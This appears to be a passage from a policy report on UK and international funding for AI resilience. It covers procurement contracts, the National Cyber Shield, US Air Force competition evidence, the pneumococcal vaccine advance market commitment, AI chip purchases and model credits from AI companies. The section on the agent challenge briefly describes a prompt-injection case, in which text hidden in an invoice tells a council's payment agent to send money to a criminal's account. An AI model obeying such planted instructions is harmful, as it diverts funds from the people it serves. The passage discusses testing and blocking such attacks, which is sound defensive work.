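| What the government gets | Findings or tools, if the work succeeds | A prototype and evidence of how it performs | Something it can use at once |
| Main UK legal regime | Subsidy rules, if the recipient is a business | An exemption from the Procurement Act 2023 for research and development services | The Procurement Act 2023 |

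The government uses the first two routes for AI. Innovate UK's *Sovereign AI* offers companies grants for early proofs of concept under a subsidy scheme. The *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, run by the science and technology department (DSIT), relies on the research exemption to award up to eight identical contracts. The exemption covers research but not bulk orders of the finished product, so a company that does well in a trial usually has to compete again for the bulk order.

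### The terms of the scheme

Contracts run from £250,000 to £10 million, and Sovereign AI expects most to be worth £1 million to £3 million (*Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups*, 2026). Applicants must be small or medium-sized companies registered in the UK. They don't need a minimum turnover or cash reserve, requirements that often keep young companies out of government contracts. They may get some of the money upfront if they couldn't afford to take part otherwise. AISI made a similar concession when applicants to its Challenge Fund complained about having to wait for payment.

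The scheme is for "demonstrator-stage" technology, which is past early research but not yet proven in real conditions. Officials from the Sovereign AI unit and the departments concerned assess the bids with independent technical experts, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

Companies keep the intellectual property they create, and the government encourages them to sell the resulting tools elsewhere. By contrast, AISI's systemic safety grants and the AI Cyber Challenge required recipients to publish their software for free. The Cyber Challenge finalists therefore had little reason to make their systems easy for strangers to install. A company that owns its tool has a strong reason to do so, but a school that can't afford the tool gets no protection from it, and other researchers can't build on the code.

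### The challenge on AI agents

Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* gives companies two options, which they can combine. The first is to develop an evidence-based, preferably automated way for an organisation's security chief to judge the risks of a specific agent in a specific job. The second is to reduce those risks through the agent's architecture, monitoring and controls.

A local council, for instance, might want an agent to read invoices and pay them. A criminal could hide text in an invoice that instructs the agent to send the money to a different account. The agent could also stop working on the day payments are due, and the challenge covers such failures as well as attacks. A tool of the first type might test the agent on hundreds of invoices containing hidden instructions and estimate how often it pays the criminal. The council might then decide to let the agent prepare payments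 but not send them. A tool of the second type would enforce that decision, for example by blocking any payment to a new account until a person approves it. Neither tool changes the AI model, so both count as resilience research.

A risk rating is useful only if the agents it rates as safe cause fewer incidents. This is hard to show, and a short trial may not be enough. If an agent makes a damaging mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 5,000 tasks has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes. Companies will therefore have to rely on deliberate attacks and on records from many deployments. Government departments could supply such records, which is probably the best argument for using a contract here instead of a grant.

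Sovereign AI says it will prefer solutions that support wide adoption, such as those built on open-source frameworks. This preference is weaker than AISI's condition, because a company can build on open-source frameworks without publishing its own code.

It is less clear that the research needs public money. Banks and retailers that use agents benefit from tools that keep the agents under control, so agent security has paying customers, unlike much resilience research. The government can also build on LASR, a UK programme of AI security research that has worked with small companies on tools to ensure that agent platforms run only verified components and that agents have no more access than they need. A government contract adds the most when companies can build a tool but can't find a respected customer willing to test it, and adds little when they would have sold it to banks anyway.

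### The first awards, and what they are for

The October 2026 Budget added £80 million to the scheme, bringing it to £180 million. *Budget Bytes*, a commentary by the technology trade body techUK, notes that the scheme now also covers AI assurance, meaning checks on whether AI systems are trustworthy.

The government announced the first two contracts on 2 December, in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. Arondite, a defence technology company, will receive £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword will receive £2 million to give the government access to openly available models running on computers in the UK. It has 18 months and aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output.

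| Challenge | Government partner | Award announced by 2 December 2026 | Link to resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe adoption of AI agents | NCSC | None | Direct |
| AI in defence operations | Ministry of Defence | Arondite, £3.1 million | Less dependence on one supplier |
| Computing efficiency | Business and science department, and the research agency ARIA | Doubleword, £2 million | Less dependence on foreign computing |
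| NHS productivity | Health department | None | Weak |

No company appears to have won a contract for agent security yet. One may still come from the first round, since the government called Arondite and Doubleword the first winners, and a further round was due to open on 7 December. Two awards within about three months is also fast for a government, so it would be too early to call the agent challenge a failure.

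The scheme as a whole looks more like industrial policy than resilience policy. DSIT's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* presents the Sovereign AI unit as a £500 million investment in British founders, growth and jobs. ITPro's *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services* reports that the government also worries about start-ups leaving the UK as they grow and hopes the procurement scheme will help keep them. Both winners will do all their development work in the UK.

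Industrial and resilience aims sometimes coincide. For example, an army that can switch models can keep working when one supplier fails. But the aims conflict if the best tool for testing agents comes from a Dutch company, because the scheme can't pay for it. The government has not said how it will divide the £180 million among the challenges. An equal split would give agent security £45 million, or 15 to 45 contracts of the usual size. However, the government plans further challenges, which would reduce that share unless some of them also concern security.

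"First customer" also overstates the government's role so far. The Royal Navy and two other parts of the armed forces already used Arondite's software, and the company had recently won a separate Navy contract worth millions. Doubleword had worked on Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer, and was among the companies to which Sovereign AI gave computing time in April, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s Sovereign AI supports supercomputing and drug discovery AI startups*. Known suppliers are a safe choice for a new scheme, but these companies have so much other public support that it will be hard to tell what the contracts add.

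### The National Cyber Shield

The government's second plan to buy AI defences is entirely about security. In April 2026 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, called on AI companies to help build a "national cyber shield" that would find and repair software flaws at machine speed. He said the state could not protect its most important systems just by buying off-the-shelf products (Computer Weekly, *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*). The Budget provided £60 million for the first phase. According to Professional Security, this includes a £25 million AI and Cyber Security Challenge Fund for UK innovation. The government will also explore a "regulatory deployment sandbox" to help companies get new tools into use.

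The shield is a five-year programme in which the NCSC supplies the core platform and data, and companies build the defensive tools, as techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* explains. The tools would include "red" agents, which look for weaknesses as an attacker would, and "blue" agents, which defend. According to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*, the agents would first identify vulnerabilities and threats, then move gradually towards automatic repair.

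A common platform should prevent some of the waste seen in the AI Cyber Challenge, where seven teams separately built the same basic tools. The NCSC can also see attacks on organisations across the country, while no start-up can. But a company that designs a tool around the NCSC's platform may have only one possible customer.

Defence is harder to automate than attack, which Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, calls an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. An attacker's agent can break things with little consequence for the attacker, but a defender's agent that shuts down the wrong connection may cut off a hospital. The NCSC therefore suggests that organisations rank defensive actions by risk and automate the safest first, which are often those that advise a person without changing the system.

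Chismon wants research into proving that an action is safe before a machine takes it. For example, AI might analyse traffic logs to show that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect, so that it can close the others. It might also examine a program to establish every network connection the program could make. No one sells a product that reliably does this, so it would be a good subject for pre-commercial procurement. The research is also risky, and some of the companies doing it will probably fail.

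Critics have mostly complained about the lack of detail. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told SecurityBrief UK that one of the plan's six capabilities, national scanning for weaknesses, already existed, while others depended on research that had yet to succeed. He also objected to the lack of a timeline or budget. The £60 million has since provided a budget but not a timeline. In November techUK was still asking how its members could take part, and James Mackay, who runs the training company MetaCompliance, pointed out that nobody knew when the tools would be ready or how far they would act without human oversight. If the challenge fund made awards of £1 million to £3 million, it could support 8 to 25 projects.

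### Whether to specify the product

A government that pays for research has to decide how precisely to describe what it wants. The best evidence on this comes from the US Air Force, which awards research contracts to small companies through competitions. Traditionally it asked for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

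*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two types of competition, which ran at the same time and used the same review process. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined how many of the top proposals won. The economists could therefore use the cut-off method from Howell's study of energy grants. Their main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before.

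| Outcome after winning | Open competition | Specific competition |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the research programme | 11.4 percentage points more likely | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | 12 points more likely | No significant effect |
| At least one new patent | 8.9 points more likely | No increase |
| Further awards from the same programme | No effect | More likely, though the evidence is weak |

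The first result is the most relevant to resilience because it is the closest to uptake. The increase of 11.4 percentage points is large, given that only about one in six companies in the sample later won such a contract. The open awards were also cheaper than the specific ones, at about $50,000 each compared with $150,000. Bringing one extra company into military contracting took roughly nine open awards, or $440,000. This excludes the larger follow-on awards that many winners received, which averaged about $830,000.

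Openness itself seems to have helped, although the open competitions also attracted younger companies, more of them from places like Silicon Valley, which might have been better at using the money. Among 507 companies that had applied to a specific competition and then to an open one, winning the open award still raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. Among the specific competitions, the more loosely worded ones led to more patents. Companies apparently knew of uses for their technology that the Air Force had not thought of.

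The size of the effect is quite uncertain, and a later contract could be for a different technology from the one in the original award. One of the economists, Jason Rathje, works for the Air Force. Still, the study's design is much stronger than anything available on AI resilience, and the contrast between the two types of competition appears in several tests.

The NCSC's challenge describes a problem and lets companies choose the method, so it resembles the loosely worded competitions. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, published by Microeconomic Insights, suggests that open calls suit modular technologies with civilian uses. Software for supervising AI agents is modular and has civilian uses. However, a fully open call, such as the one for AISI's systemic safety grants, risks attracting no proposals for what the government most needs.

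The size of the UK contracts is more worrying. The positive results are for small first awards that funded a few months of work to show that an idea was useful. Howell and colleagues found no effect from the second-stage awards of $300,000 to $2 million, which paid for prototypes. The UK contracts are much more like these second-stage awards, at £1 million to £3 million for a demonstrator. This doesn't mean the larger awards were useless, because the prospect of winning one may be part of what made the small first award effective. But Sovereign AI could add a first round of, say, 50 awards of £40,000. That would cost £2 million, the same as Doubleword's contract.

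### European evidence

European studies are also fairly positive about procurement, although their methods are weaker. *Innovation on demand* (2009), by Birgit Aschhoff and Wolfgang Sofka, used survey data on more than 1,100 German companies. Companies that had innovated because of public orders had more success selling new products, especially small companies in struggling regions. However, companies already good at developing new products may also have been better at winning the orders.

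Dirk Czarnitzki, Paul Hünermund and Nima Moshgbar deal with this problem better in *Public Procurement of Innovation* (2020), which uses a 2009 German reform that explicitly allowed public bodies to require innovation when they invited companies to bid. Contracts with such requirements increased companies' sales of new products, but these were mostly improvements on existing products, and few were new to the market.

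This is plausible, since officials who must justify every purchase have good reasons to avoid anything too unusual. Modest improvements may be enough for agent security. For example, a council would benefit a lot from a well-designed approval step for payments, which requires no scientific advance. But ordinary procurement with an innovation clause is unlikely to produce the proofs that Chismon wants.

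### When the pilot works and nobody buys

Schemes like Sovereign AI's often fail after the research has succeeded. A start-up builds a tool, and a department tries it and likes it but places no order after the initial contract ends. techUK considers the route from successful pilots to actual contracts one of the main open questions about Sovereign AI.

A trial can end without a purchase even if everyone involved behaves sensibly. A central unit pays for the trial from a research budget, but the department has to pay for years of use from its running budget, which it has already committed to other things. The staff who tested the tool may have no authority to buy it. If the department does decide to buy, it will normally hold a new competition, and a larger company that has watched the trial can enter with its own version. Established suppliers already have a strong position. According to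 CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, ten companies receive 39 per cent of the Ministry of Defence's procurement budget.

Companies consider their chances of winning a government order before they invest in a product. Suppose a start-up would need another £3 million to turn its demonstrator into a finished product, and a government-wide order would bring in £9 million after the costs of supplying it. The investment makes sense only if the chance of the order is better than one in three. A start-up that thinks the chance is one in six will take the research contract, deliver the demonstrator and move on to other work.

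Some government pilots do continue. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government extended a programme after two pilots had helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in its own systems and detect possible threats. The government was using AI on its own systems and could count the results within months, advantages that a start-up with an unfamiliar method for rating the risk of agents does not have.

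The most direct remedy is to settle the purchase before the trial begins. The department would set money aside, agree on a test the tool must pass, and name the official who could buy it. UK procurement law allows a single competition to cover development and the later purchase, though such a competition takes longer to set up than a research contract. An option to buy is safer for the government than a firm promise, because AI changes so quickly that a tool may be out of date by the end of an 18-month trial. A full purchase guarantee, like those donors have offered for vaccines, would give companies more certainty but require a much more exact specification.

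For the agent challenge, even a guaranteed government order would solve only part of the problem. The people who need these tools are security chiefs in thousands of companies, councils and hospitals. The NCSC does not buy software for them, but it publishes advice that many of them follow. If a tool performs well, a detailed public report on the NCSC's tests could help the company more than the contract, much as the Royal Agricultural Society's medals had more effect than its cash prizes.

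## The advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines

A start-up whose security tool does well in a government trial may still get no orders. Donors or governments can reduce that risk with an advance market commitment (AMC), a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that doesn't exist yet. Like a prize, an AMC costs the donors almost nothing if every developer fails. It also pays little for a working product that nobody wants, because donors pay most of the money per unit that customers take. This makes it a natural candidate for resilience research, which often stalls between invention and use.

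The best-studied AMC is for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Companies already had a vaccine for the strains common in rich countries, and vaccines for the strains common in poor countries were in late-stage trials. But manufacturers might not build enough factory capacity to supply countries that could pay very little. New vaccines had typically reached the poorest countries at least ten years after rich ones.

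### The terms of the deal

Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the UK and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to the scheme, which opened in 2009. Gavi, an international partnership that buys vaccines for poor countries, ran it with the World Bank and two United Nations agencies. Cernuschi, Furrer and colleagues (2011), most of whom worked for Gavi or the World Bank, explain the rules in *Advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines*.

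A manufacturer had to promise to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each, which was close to the estimated cost of production. In return, it received a top-up that raised the price to $7 for roughly the first fifth of its doses. The higher early price was meant to repay the cost of new factories quickly, while the cap kept the vaccine affordable afterwards.

Each company's share of the $1.5 billion depended on how much it agreed to supply. Donors aimed for 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year got 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. That paid for the $3.50 top-up on about 64 million of the 300 million doses it would supply over ten years. The company could earn up to $1.275 billion in total, an average of $4.25 per dose. GSK and Pfizer each signed up for 30 million doses a year in the first round.

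Tying the subsidy to capacity gives a company more reason to build a large factory. Suppose the donors had instead offered a top-up of $3.50 per dose to any company until the fund ran out, and only one company had a vaccine. The fund would have covered about 430 million doses. With a factory making 20 million doses a year, the company would have collected all the money in 21 years. With a factory ten times the size, it would have collected the same amount in about two years. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), who had all advised on the design of the scheme, therefore recommend in *Advance Market Commitments* that the subsidy be tied to promised capacity, as the donors did.

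The vaccine had to meet a specification written by WHO experts. Seventy-three countries below an income limit could take part if at least 70 per cent of their children already received a standard combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. This requirement helped to ensure that a country could deliver the new doses. Participating countries paid 20 cents per dose, a small part of the price, and Gavi paid the rest.

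Manufacturers still bore some risk. The scheme guaranteed each of them sales of only 45 per cent of one year's supply, or 13.5 million doses for a company that had promised 30 million a year. If countries ordered less than expected, the company would be left with an underused factory.

The $1.5 billion was also only a fraction of what the vaccines would cost. Two billion doses at $3.50 come to $7 billion, most of which Gavi had to raise. The World Bank effectively guaranteed the top-up money by putting it on its balance sheet, but Gavi's share depended on continued donations. By early 2011 Gavi was trying to raise $4.1 billion. Light (2011), in *Saving the pneumococcal AMC and GAVI*, blamed much of the shortfall on Gavi's decisions, especially the AMC, which he called a costly "surplus contract".

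### What the vaccine did, and what the promise did

Sixty of the 73 countries were using the vaccine by 2016, and they received more than 160 million doses a year. By 2018 it reached nearly half of the children in eligible countries, a higher share than in the rest of the world. The share would have been higher if India, by far the largest of these countries, had not waited until 2017 and then started in only five states. Kremer and colleagues estimate that more than 150 million children received the vaccine and that it saved about 700,000 lives. At the initial prices, each extra year of healthy life cost only $83.

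However, these are benefits of the vaccines, and some would have come without the AMC, as Kremer and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody knows when the vaccines would otherwise have reached poor countries, or at what price.

They estimate the difference the AMC made by comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi helped countries buy both vaccines at around the same time, but only the pneumococcal one had an AMC. In Gavi countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine did, and shortages were less severe. If pneumococcal coverage had grown as slowly as rotavirus coverage, 67 million fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

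If the AMC caused all of that difference, it accounts for nearly half of the children immunised by 2018. But one comparison can't establish that. Rotavirus vaccines came out two years earlier and were made with different technology, and any manufacturing problem specific to them would make the AMC look more effective than it was. Kremer and colleagues looked at all six vaccines introduced around that time and gave sensible reasons for rejecting four of the others, but they chose the comparison after seeing how the rollouts had gone. Reviewers who publicly evaluated the paper in *Unjournal Evals* suggested checking how robust its estimates are.

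The AMC could have been worthwhile even if its effect was much smaller. Spending $1.5 billion to gain 12 million years of healthy life works out to $125 per year. If only a tenth of the difference was due to the AMC, the cost rises to $1,250, plus less than $100 for the extra doses. This is still below $1,638, the average income per person in Gavi countries in 2009, which the WHO used as its limit for a "highly cost-effective" treatment. That limit is generous, though, and donors with cheaper ways to save lives should have used those first.

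The same uncertainty affects the argument about price. Activists complained that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little would have been a much worse mistake than offering too much, because companies might have refused and children would have gone without the vaccine. They calculate that if the savings from a $2 price had gone to health programmes at the limit of $1,638 per year of healthy life, the lower price would have been better only if the chance of refusal was below 1.5 per cent. If the savings could have bought a year of healthy life for $150, the chance of refusal could have been as high as 25 per cent. Both companies later continued to supply the vaccine at $2.90, so at least one would probably have accepted less than $3.50 from the start.

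There is therefore fairly good evidence that the AMC expanded supply, but much less that it led to new research. GSK and Pfizer had nearly finished their vaccines before the scheme opened. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019 and was expected to cost $2 per dose, but it had also received substantial push funding. Cernuschi and colleagues accept that the scheme provides little evidence about whether an AMC can encourage early-stage research.

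### The developer's calculation

A company deciding whether to develop a product can compare what it expects to earn with what it must spend. It should go ahead if

*p* × *m* × *Q* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of success, *m* is the margin on each unit (the price minus the cost of making it), *Q* is the number of units it would sell, and *C* is the money it has to spend before it can sell any. An AMC raises *m*, and usually makes *Q* more certain.

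The table applies this to two hypothetical vaccines. One is at an early stage, and the company has to spend $200 million on research that has a one-in-five chance of success. The other is nearly finished, and the company has to spend $225 million on a factory. These amounts are realistic, since Snyder (2011) notes that investment in research and capacity for a new vaccine can reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

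| | Early stage, no AMC | Early stage, $5 top-up | Nearly finished, no AMC | Nearly finished, 50-cent top-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success (*p*) | 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Margin per dose (*m*) | $1 | $6 | $1 | $1.50 |
| Doses sold (*Q*) | 200 million | 200 million | 200 million | 200 million |
| Expected earnings | $40 million | $240 million | $180 million | $270 million |
| Cost to the company (*C*) | $200 million | $200 million | $225 million | $225 million |
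| Does it invest? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Donors pay if it succeeds | Nothing | $1 billion | Nothing | $100 million |

The early-stage vaccine needs ten times as much money, although the company spends slightly less on it. As with a prize, the reward for success must also cover the likely failures. For the nearly finished vaccine, the company can't recover its research costs whether or not it builds a factory, so donors only need to make the factory worth building. The gap is even wider in practice because an early-stage developer may wait ten years for its first sale and will value that money less.

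Companies also worry that the margin will disappear. Once a company has built a factory, it is better off selling at any price above the cost of production than not selling. A buyer who knows this can bargain hard, and a company that expects this won't build the factory. Economists call this the hold-up problem. In the formal model in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022), an AMC works by fixing the terms before the company invests, and the best design depends heavily on how far along the product is in development.

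One example is how many companies should share the reward. If two companies succeed with the early-stage vaccine and each sells 100 million doses, neither can expect to earn more than $120 million from an investment of $200 million. The pneumococcal donors divided their fund because they wanted competition and a secure supply, which was reasonable for vaccines that were nearly ready. For an early-stage product, donors might have to promise most of the fund to the first company to succeed, or offer a much larger fund.

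Donors can also combine an AMC with a grant. Without a grant, the early-stage company needs a top-up of at least $4 per dose, which costs donors $800 million if the company succeeds and $160 million on average. If donors first give it $100 million for research, a top-up of $1.50 is enough. They then pay $300 million if the company succeeds, or $60 million on average, so the expected total is still $160 million. But the company has to raise only half as much money, which may determine whether a small company can take part. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, studied the pneumococcal scheme and Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines, and also concluded that AMCs need other policies alongside them.

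### Products a contract can describe

An AMC for resilience would have the best chance with a product whose specification will still make sense when the product arrives, such as an air disinfection device. A contract could require the device to remove 90 per cent of a harmless test microbe from a standard room within ten minutes, while staying below limits on noise, price and exposure to ultraviolet light. Any competent laboratory could check this. The test would probably still be useful in ten years, because even with AI's help, a terrorist would find it hard to design a virus that a good filter doesn't catch.

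A sensor that detects pathogens in the air is somewhat harder to specify. The contract could list 30 viruses, the concentration at which the device must detect each one, and how many false alarms it may give. But a sensor that recognises only those 30 would miss a newly designed virus, which is one of the main things people fear from AI. Donors could instead ask for a device that reads any genetic material it collects and flags what looks dangerous. Such a device is closer to what society needs, but further from completion and harder to test.

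A well-specified product still needs a buyer. Cernuschi and colleagues think an AMC is easier to set up when one organisation buys on behalf of many users, as Gavi does. Schools, care homes and offices have no such buyer. A government could create one, but it would also have to make sure people switch the devices on.

The pneumococcal scheme checked demand by asking countries to pay a small amount themselves. Kremer and colleagues call this a "market test" and consider it most useful for early-stage products, because the specification may turn out to be wrong or the product may no longer be needed. For example, if scientists wiped out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, countries would not pay even 20 cents for an excellent malaria vaccine, and the donors would keep their money.

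The test is less reliable for resilience products because of spillovers. A health ministry that buys a vaccine considers everyone it protects in the country, but a school that buys an air cleaner may consider only its own pupils. A $1,000 device may be worth more than that to society even if the school refuses to pay $200 towards it. The school's contribution should therefore be very small, or the local health authority should pay it.

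Donors should also check whether they need an AMC. Shops already sell portable air filters, so a government that wants more of them can order them in bulk. An AMC is more useful when manufacturers could soon make a better device but won't build a factory without a guaranteed market.

### Products with an opponent

A deepfake detector is much harder than a vaccine to describe in a binding contract. Suppose donors promise $100 million for a detector that catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags no more than 1 per cent of real videos. They have to specify which fakes. If they choose a fixed collection of videos from 2026, a company can build a detector that passes in 2028, and the donors would have to pay for it even though the people making fakes have moved on to new software by then.

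If the contract specifies "fakes in circulation at the time of delivery", the company has to bet on how quickly its opponents will improve. If it would spend $30 million on development and has a 60 per cent chance of passing the fixed test, it needs a reward of at least $50 million. If it has only a 20 per cent chance against the fakes circulating in 2028, it needs at least $150 million. The detector may also not work for long. Anyone who can use it can keep altering a fake until it passes, so widespread use may make the detector less effective.

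Pneumococcus changes over time, but nobody is redesigning it to defeat the vaccine, so a ten-year promise to supply the same vaccine is valuable. Such a promise for a detector is nearly worthless because people will adapt to evade it. Spam filters, fraud detection and tools that stop hackers from hijacking AI agents face similar problems.

One partial answer is to pay in instalments and keep testing. An independent laboratory could collect new fakes every three months and keep them secret until the test, and donors could pay $10 million each time the detector passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory similarly uses hidden test programs for TRACTOR. Donors would not keep paying for a detector that had stopped working, so the company would have a reason to keep updating it.

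The drawback is that donors have to set aside much more than the developer can expect to receive. The payments could total $120 million over three years, but if the detector has a 10 per cent chance of failing each test and never recovers from a failure, the developer can expect only about $65 million. Donors would still have to keep the full $120 million available, and pay for a laboratory that is good at finding new fakes. The developer would also have to trust that the laboratory won't make the test harder to save the donors money.

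Instead of specifying every detail, the contract could let a panel of experts, or the news agencies and platforms that would use the detector, judge whether it is worth having. This avoids paying for a detector that meets the specification but isn't useful. But it brings back the hold-up problem that the AMC was supposed to solve. A company that thinks the panel has a 60 per cent chance of approving a good detector will demand a reward about two-thirds larger. Panel members may also become more reluctant to approve if their budget shrinks.

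Donors could limit this risk by combining the two methods. They could promise half the money for passing a rolling test and leave the other half to users, who would choose among the detectors that passed. But if the threat and the product change every few months, it may be simpler to give several teams research contracts and renew the contracts of those that do well, as DARPA does. The government would bear more of the risk, but it could change the requirements without breaking a promise.

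### Which products donors are likely to choose

Donors and politicians also have reasons to prefer a product that is nearly finished. Kremer and colleagues point out that companies with such a product have more reason to lobby for it and for a specification that excludes their rivals. A politician who backs an early-stage product may have left office before it succeeds. But Kremer and colleagues also argue that AMCs for early-stage products might bring larger benefits, so they suggest launching several smaller AMCs together, some likely to succeed soon and others in the distant future. A bundle for resilience might include improved air cleaners for schools and a sensor that can detect an unfamiliar virus.

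By 2011, the UK's aid department had begun exploring AMCs for low-carbon technology, and Canada and the US were leading work on AMCs for agriculture. The UK government has since applied the idea to AI, but for computer chips rather than research on societal resilience.

### The UK's promise to buy AI chips

In November 2025 the UK government announced an AMC of up to £100 million for AI hardware from British start-ups. It was the first of its kind in the country and still had to pass due diligence, according to techUK's *New package puts AI at the heart of “national renewal”* (2025). In June 2026 the government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the amount to £150 million. The money is for inference chips, which run trained AI models. The chips will go into a new £750 million supercomputer for researchers, small companies and public bodies.

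The government planned to award the money in summer 2026. At the end of July, DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice seeking a site for the supercomputer, still described the AMC as "upcoming" and gave early 2028 as the expected date for the first chips to be in use. The government appears not to have announced a winner by early December.

The UK's plan to buy AI chips from British firms is industrial policy, not resilience policy. Stan (2026), in *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms*, reports that the purchases are meant to stop chip companies from leaving for the US. In *A decisive shift to power British AI* (2026), the UK government hopes that Britain can win 5 per cent of a trillion-dollar market, with tens of thousands of well-paid jobs. A faster chip does not in itself protect anyone from harm caused by AI, though a domestic supplier might help if foreign chips became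 unavailable, and some researchers may use the supercomputer to study resilience.

The scheme still illustrates how hard it is to write a specification. The chips have to outperform current state-of-the-art hardware. If "current" means the best chip when the contract is signed, the winner could deliver a chip in 2028 that competitors have already surpassed. If it means the best chip at delivery, the company's chances of meeting the specification depend on how fast Nvidia's chips improve.

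It is also unclear how much difference £150 million will make. In November the government and the state-owned British Business Bank joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, a company that might compete for the money. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* puts Fractile's value at more than £5 billion. A company that can raise that much may benefit more from having a respected first customer than from the payment.

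Under the hardware plan, the government will also spend £18 million on hardware security research, which is much closer to resilience. This includes research into protection against the memory flaws that TRACTOR addresses in software. CHERI, a British technology, builds such protection into the processor. A contract can specify which kinds of memory error a chip must block, and a laboratory can test whether it does. Buyers have little incentive to pay extra for such a chip while software makers haven't adapted their programs. It would suit a resilience AMC better than a faster inference chip would, but for now the government is supporting it with research funding.

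## Donations and model credits from AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a new UK biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits. The maximum is more than the £150 million the government plans to spend on British AI chips. The laboratory can spend the credits only on those companies' products. AI companies also give cash for work on resilience and sometimes let defenders use a powerful model before its general release.

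| Arrangement | What the donor gives | Who receives it | Who selects | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal Resilience Fund (2024) | $2 million in cash | Non-profit groups, four of them named | Microsoft and OpenAI | Training and guidance planned, with no published targets |
| OpenAI Foundation pledge (2025) | $25 billion for AI resilience and curing diseases | Mostly non-profits and research institutions | The foundation | $1 billion in grants approved for all causes, several hundred million dollars paid |
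| Project Glasswing (2026) | Early access to a strong model | About 50 partners at first | Anthropic | Over 10,000 serious flaws found by partners, few known repairs in open-source software |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab (2026) | Up to £200 million in credits, beside £100 million of public money | One new laboratory | The government | Too early to tell |

### From $2 million to $25 billion

The Societal Resilience Fund paid mostly for teaching. Microsoft (2024) named four recipients when it launched the fund with OpenAI. One would train Americans over 50 to understand AI, and another would train election officials, campaigners and journalists around the world. A third, a coalition that develops labels showing where media came from, would run an educational campaign. The fourth, the Partnership on AI, would update its guidelines on synthetic media, which is the only one of the four projects that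 comes close to resilience research.

Two billion people were due to vote that year, so the fund amounted to a tenth of a cent per voter. It also fulfilled commitments that the two companies had already made to the White House and in an industry agreement on elections, so they might have spent the money on something similar anyway.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, works on a much larger scale. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued its stake in the company at about $130 billion. The foundation pledged $25 billion in October 2025 without giving a time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The pledge covers AI resilience and curing diseases, and the foundation does not appear to have said how much each will get.

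The non-profit gave away only $7.6 million in 2024. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news item from 4 December 2026, reports that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. At that rate, the foundation would take almost 17 years to commit $25 billion, or longer if the $1 billion includes grants for jobs and community programmes, which seem to be outside the pledge.

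It isn't clear how much of the money paid so far went to resilience. The best guide is Zaremba's figure of more than $130 million, about half a per cent of the pledge, though the foundation was still finalising those grants when he wrote. For comparison, its first life sciences grants came to $100 million.

One of the resilience grants, $17.2 million from the foundation to SecureBio, has unusually clear goals. SecureBio is a non-profit that reads the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs without deciding in advance which viruses to look for. In *Building a three day early warning*, it promises to cut the time from sample to result to three days within a year and to extend the swab programme to three more cities. Other donors had already paid to show that the method works, so this grant is meant to make it fast enough to be useful. A grant can fund that improvement without the exact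 specification that an advance market commitment needs.

### What a credit is worth

Donors usually value credits at list price, which is more than the credits cost them. Suppose that running the models costs OpenAI and Anthropic 40 per cent of the list price. If the biosecurity laboratory would otherwise have bought nothing from them, £200 million of credits costs them £80 million. If it would have bought £50 million worth anyway, they also lose the £30 million profit on those sales, and the total cost rises to £110 million. In either case, the cost reaches the full £200 million only if the companies are so short of computing power that they could have sold everything the laboratory uses to other customers.

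Credits may be worth less to the recipient than their face value. A laboratory that would rather have £70 million in cash than £200 million in credits should count the credits as £70 million. It would be wrong to add the full £200 million to the laboratory's other £100 million and describe it as a £300 million laboratory.

HM Treasury announced the laboratory in October 2026 as part of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which also includes the £65 million for monitoring and countermeasures. The laboratory will use AI to detect and track biological threats. It will work with Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology.

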